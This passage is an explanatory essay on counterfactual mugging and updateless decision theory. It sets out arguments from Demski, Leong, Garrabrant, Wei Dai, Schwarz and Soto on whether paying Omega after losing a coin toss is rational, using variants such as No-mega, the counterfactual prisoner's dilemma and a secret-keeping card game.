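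The 50% figure may not reflect a belief, because it depends on counting a dollar lost by one copy as a full dollar, however many copies there are. If you cared instead about the average wealth of the copies in each world, a loss in the red room after heads would hardly matter, and you would pay almost $1 for the same ticket with the same prior. Dai was less troubled than Yudkowsky, having posted a similar idea to a mailing list in 2001, but recalled thinking then that it was "a really alien way of reasoning" that people probably couldn't practise.

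### No-mega

UDT does not always recommend paying Omega. The answer depends on how likely you thought you were to meet No-mega, who gives $10,000 only to people who would have refused Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise meet Omega, the two policies are worth

- Pay Omega after tails: (1 − *p*) × $4,950
- Refuse: *p* × $10,000

Paying and refusing are worth the same when *p* = 4,950 / 14,950, the threshold of about one in three. If you had no reason to expect one being more than the other, *p* would be 0.5, so refusing would be worth $5,000 and paying $2,475.

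Meeting Omega doesn't change this. A reasoner who updates can then disregard No-mega, but UDT keeps using the probabilities from before the meeting. The usual figure of $4,950 leaves out No-mega, in effect giving it a probability of zero. Once you include it, UDT recommends paying Omega only if you initially thought No-mega was less than about half as likely as Omega.

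## Is it rational to pay after losing the toss?

UDT recommends paying, but that doesn't show paying is rational. Someone who has just seen tails, and who never committed to paying, can reasonably ask why the probabilities from before the toss should still matter.

### Choosing how to decide

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, defends paying on the grounds that people study decision theory to work out how to make future decisions. They should therefore judge a procedure by how well they now expect it to do, and before any toss, they should expect to do better with a procedure that involves paying. Followers of CDT or EDT can apply the same test, and they will want their future selves to decide roughly as UDT does. They won't change back when Omega arrives, because by then they will use the procedure they adopted to judge whether to pay.

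Demski thinks the usual defence of refusing to pay is circular. If you ask which act has the highest expected value given that the coin landed tails, you have already assumed that you should update on the result, and any decision theory can look right when judged by its own standard.

In December 2019, Chris Leong asked on LessWrong why anyone should pay. Leong accepted Demski's argument for future muggings but wanted a reason to pay in one already under way. In Newcomb's problem, if you act as though you had committed to taking one box, you discover that you were in effect committed, and you end up rich. But if you refuse to pay after tails, as though you had made no commitment, you only discover that you hadn't made one, and you keep your $100.

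Leong also thought Demski's own argument was circular. Paying does better on average, but that average includes the heads world, and the dispute is over whether that world should still count. Demski answered that the problem needs both sides of the coin, since without heads Omega is just asking for $100 out of the blue. Leong replied that this makes heads a counterfactual possibility, not an actual one.

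Higher stakes make refusal more tempting. Leong imagined a version in which paying means losing a hand, and the reward if the coin had landed heads would have been your life. Demski still considered this a good deal, and compared it to sacrificing your hand for someone who would risk great harm to save you. But that person exists, unlike the self who saw heads, so the comparison assumes what Leong was questioning.

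Demski conceded that an agent might refuse a few muggings before it learned to pay, and that no single refusal is clearly irrational. Leong remarked that, when the mugging happens only once, this sounds a lot like saying you may refuse. Leong seems right, because Demski's argument is about what kind of agent to become, and it applies to a particular toss only if you became that agent before you saw the result. You may have more time to do so than Nesov's story suggests. As Leong noted, even if the game began before you were born, you could resolve to pay in all such cases before learning that you are in one.

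Someone who refuses can also deny being inconsistent. Philosophers call a chooser "sophisticated" if they predict their own later choices and plan around them. Such a chooser expects to refuse after tails, so they never plan to pay and never break a plan. In the comments on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Wei Dai replied that sophisticated choice seems to lack "self-endorsement" (much like Yudkowsky's reflective consistency), because before learning the result, the chooser would switch to a theory that pays if they could. This is again a test from before the toss, so it doesn't answer Leong.

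If you are unsure who is right, you might pay as a hedge. Paying is worth $4,950 if the heads world counts and loses $100 if it doesn't, so you should pay if you give more than about a 2% probability to the view that it counts. Leong mentions nearly the same figure, one in 50, but points out that hedging doesn't explain which view is correct.

### Who gets the benefit

*Two Types of Updatelessness*, a LessWrong post, helps explain why the case for paying is weaker here than in similar problems. In "all-upside" problems, such as Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, deciding by your earlier probabilities leaves you better off in the situation you are in. Counterfactual mugging is a "mixed-upside" problem, in which the gain goes to other possible versions of you that you no longer believe are real, and whether there is an expected gain at all depends on the probabilities you started with.

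A commenter objected that the gain goes to a different possible self in both types of problem, and proposed another distinction. A hitchhiker who would refuse to pay never reaches town, so refusing rules out the situation in which it happens, whereas someone who refuses Omega still exists and is $100 better off. On either account, you can consistently pay the driver and refuse Omega, as TDT does.

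### A version in which payers always gain

Leong and another LessWrong user, cousin_it, independently devised a symmetric version called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid after the other result.

| Policy | You end with, after heads | You end with, after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
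| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Leong argues against the principle that any fact you know before deciding must hold in every option you compare. If you apply this principle and treat what you would have done had the coin landed the other way as a separate matter, paying seems only to cost you $100. You therefore refuse whichever way the coin lands and get nothing, while someone who always pays gets $9,900 either way.

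A critic replied that the symmetric version gives you no reason to pay in counterfactual mugging. In the symmetric version, the same reasoning produces your response to heads and your response to tails, so by paying you ensure that Omega predicted you would pay and gives you real money. That is a reason to pay even if you don't care about a counterfactual self. In counterfactual mugging, paying brings you nothing in the actual world, so you can pay in the symmetric version and still refuse here.

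Leong accepted the objection and suggested charging $200 after tails, so that being willing to pay after one result would no longer guarantee being willing to pay after the other. But people who always pay would still end up with $9,900 or $9,800 in the actual world. The symmetric version is therefore a good argument against CDT, which refuses because the prediction has already been made, but not against a theory like TDT that recognises the link between the two responses.

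In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leong replaces the prize with a threat. Omega makes a sealed prediction of what you would have done if the coin had landed the other way, asks you for $1, and does $1 million of damage to you if the prediction was "refuse". Leong quotes the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who thinks that every argument for utility theory assumes you stop caring about possible worlds once an observation has ruled them out. One commenter said they would refuse because the other world doesn't exist, and Leong answered that Omega would then correctly predict refusal and punish them. But the damage happens in the actual world, so you can again pay for your own sake and still refuse in Nesov's problem.

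### Keeping a secret

Garrabrant devised a card game with the same structure as counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is High, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob loses *p*² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − *p*)² dollars if it is High, so he does best by stating his true belief. He can't see Alice's face, but he is very good at predicting how she plays.

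Suppose Alice draws Low. If she shows the card, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows Low cards, Bob will assume a hidden card is High and say 1, which costs her a dollar. If she always hides her card, Bob learns nothing and says 0.5.

| Alice's policy | Loss with Low | Loss with High | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a Low card, hide a High one | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
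| Always hide | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

If Alice holds a Low card and hides it, she gives up 25¢ to save 75¢ for a version of herself with a High card, who doesn't exist. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging*, Garrabrant prefers this game because Omega's offer can feel like a trick, whereas Alice creates her own situation by wanting to keep a secret. People do something similar when they answer "no comment" even though they have nothing to hide.

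The game makes paying seem more familiar but gives Alice no new reason to pay. People who say "no comment" usually expect to have secrets later, so they benefit from the habit. If Alice will play only once and has already seen a Low card, hiding it costs her 25¢ and gains her nothing, and Leong's question applies to her too.

### You might be the simulation

If you might be Omega's simulation, you may have an ordinary reason to pay, even if the chance is far below one half. Let *q* be your credence that you are the simulation. If a simulated payment costs nothing and you care about the real person's money, paying is worth

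*q* × $10,000 − (1 − *q*) × $100,

which is positive whenever *q* is above 1/101, or just under 1%.

The same reasoning works if Omega simulates you only some of the time. Cooper and colleagues use a similar device for a Newcomb predictor that is right 75% of the time. Suppose that after heads, Omega runs a copy of you with probability *s*, shows it tails, and uses its answer as the prediction. Otherwise, Omega guesses without considering what you would do. Before the toss, the expected number of people who will see tails is 1/2 for real people and *s*/2 for simulated ones. If you divide your credence in those proportions, *q* is *s*/(1 + *s*), which exceeds 1/101 exactly when *s* exceeds 1/100. UDT gives the same threshold, because under UDT you should pay whenever paying raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

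The agreement follows from a more general result. Cooper and colleagues study problems in which parts of the world, such as a predictor's choice, depend on how likely you are to take each action. They prove that if this dependence is smooth enough to have a derivative, you can assign credences about where you are so that CDT accepts the policy that was best in advance. Here, "accepts" means that someone who expects to follow the policy sees no gain in acting differently on a single occasion. The result doesn't require the predictor to run actual simulations.

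But CDT may also accept bad policies. In one of their examples, a prisoner plays against a twin who has to decide twice and forgets the first decision. CDT accepts cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy in advance. It also accepts never cooperating, and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst possible policy. CDT doesn't accept bad policies in counterfactual mugging if Omega rewards someone who would pay with probability *p* exactly *p* of the time. The value before the toss is then $4,950 × *p*, and CDT accepts only paying with certainty.

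The result can also fail if the dependence has jumps, as it would if Omega rewarded only people at least 50% likely to pay. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with jumps, CDT can't accept the single best policy under any reasonable credences. By "reasonable" they mean that you give some credence to being each exact copy of you that might exist, expect your choice to make that copy's matching choice more likely, and give no credence to situations that can't occur.

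The more serious limitation in counterfactual mugging is that a simulated person may care only about what happens to them inside the simulation. If so, the real person's $10,000 gives the simulated person no reason to pay.

### Does it matter how you got here?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the idea that you should judge an act by the kind of agent who would perform it. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he criticises a theory that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed from TDT. Schwarz doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging. His main example is someone who can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend not to target people who refuse. Schwarz finds this "insane", since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

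Schwarz grants that selfish people who follow the theory might do better over a lifetime, but doesn't think this makes each of their choices rational. He would compare theories by their results across many decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about". By that standard you should refuse Omega once the coin has landed tails.

One defence of functional decision theory works less well in counterfactual mugging than in blackmail. A commenter told Schwarz that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, nobody who would refuse ever receives a threat, so the case in which refusing ruins you is impossible. In counterfactual mugging, even if Omega never errs, people who would pay still lose the toss half the time and hand over $100.

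Schwarz admits that he can't prove his test is better, and that neither side can prove its judgement about blackmail from neutral premises. Demski replies to this kind of view that highly capable agents would, if necessary, change themselves into agents that pay, and that it is unclear what else "the right decision theory" could mean. Schwarz takes it to mean the theory that picks the best choice in the situation you are actually in. The two disagree about what a theory of rational choice should evaluate, and more examples with predictors probably won't settle that.

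### Which earlier probabilities?

If you use earlier probabilities, you have to decide how much earlier. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), the LessWrong user MBlume replaces the coin with a marble in an urn. Omega may give you 1,000 units of utility if the marble is red, and asks you for 1,000 if it is blue. Your estimate of the marble's colour has gone up and down over years of gathering evidence. If you thought red was 60% likely last year and 40% likely yesterday, you should pay if you use last year's estimate but refuse if you use yesterday's. The choice of date rarely matters with Nesov's amounts, because paying is better whenever the earlier probability of heads was above 1/101.

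Keeping the old probabilities can be expensive even with a fair coin. Suppose you pay Omega, and it returns every week with the same offer about the same toss. Your original probabilities haven't changed, so you pay again. After a year you have paid $5,200 over a single toss that you knew from the start you had lost.

The problem is harder if Omega uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin. In the wiki's version, Omega uses the 10,000th digit of pi, with odd counting as heads and even as tails. If you don't know the digit beforehand, you might give odd and even a probability of one half each, and a policy of paying still looks worth $4,950 on average. But you could in principle have calculated the digit, and there is no possible world in which it is different.

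Demski accepts that even in UDT, the choice of how much information to include in the starting probabilities is partly subjective, and says it seems sensible to refuse a mugging based on the first digit of pi. Almost everyone knows that digit is 3, so they have no state of ignorance to go back to. The 10,000th digit is different, but it is hard to say where between the two you should start refusing.

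*Two Types of Updatelessness* describes the difficulty as ignoring enough mathematics to pay while keeping enough to understand the problem. If Omega's bet depends on whether a large number is prime, you would have to decide which simple tests for primes you may use. You would also need to know how Omega chose the question. A commenter pointed out that if Omega looks for complicated false statements and offers you prizes if they are true, you should refuse to pay, even if you couldn't have told that they were false.

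Another commenter wrote a program for an agent that can find only short proofs and faces a digit that takes a long proof to work out. The agent paid, but for a poor reason. It could prove what would happen if it paid, but not what would happen if it refused, because it couldn't rule out an easy proof of the digit that would lead Omega to reward everyone. A reply suggested that an agent could learn from experience which digits are hard to calculate. But if it chose its policy after too little thought, the policy might be terrible.

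Soto argues that this is a general trade-off. Letting your actions depend on what you learn helps you respond to the world, but it can also let others exploit you. In the game of Chicken, two players each choose whether to be aggressive, and both do worst if both are aggressive. If you will back down when you see aggression, your opponent can profit by being aggressive. You may therefore commit to aggression early, based on a vague guess that your opponent will back down. If your opponent reasons the same way, you both get the worst outcome.

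Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the past self still has to decide which actions should depend on which information. No single rule for deciding this works for all starting beliefs, and agents with different beliefs may fail to coordinate.

One commenter proposed updating on calculations but not on observations. Under this rule, you would pay when Omega tosses a coin and refuse when it uses a digit of pi, and the commenter was willing to lose some value in the pi case. Soto doubted that a sharp line separates calculations from observations, or that other agents would all draw it in the same place.

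Your starting probabilities may also leave out possibilities you hadn't thought of. *Open-minded updatelessness* considers agents that adopt new starting probabilities when they think of something new. Such an agent should follow the policy that is best in advance, and others shouldn't be able to exploit it by controlling which new ideas it encounters. The post defines both requirements precisely and shows that, in general, no agent can meet both.
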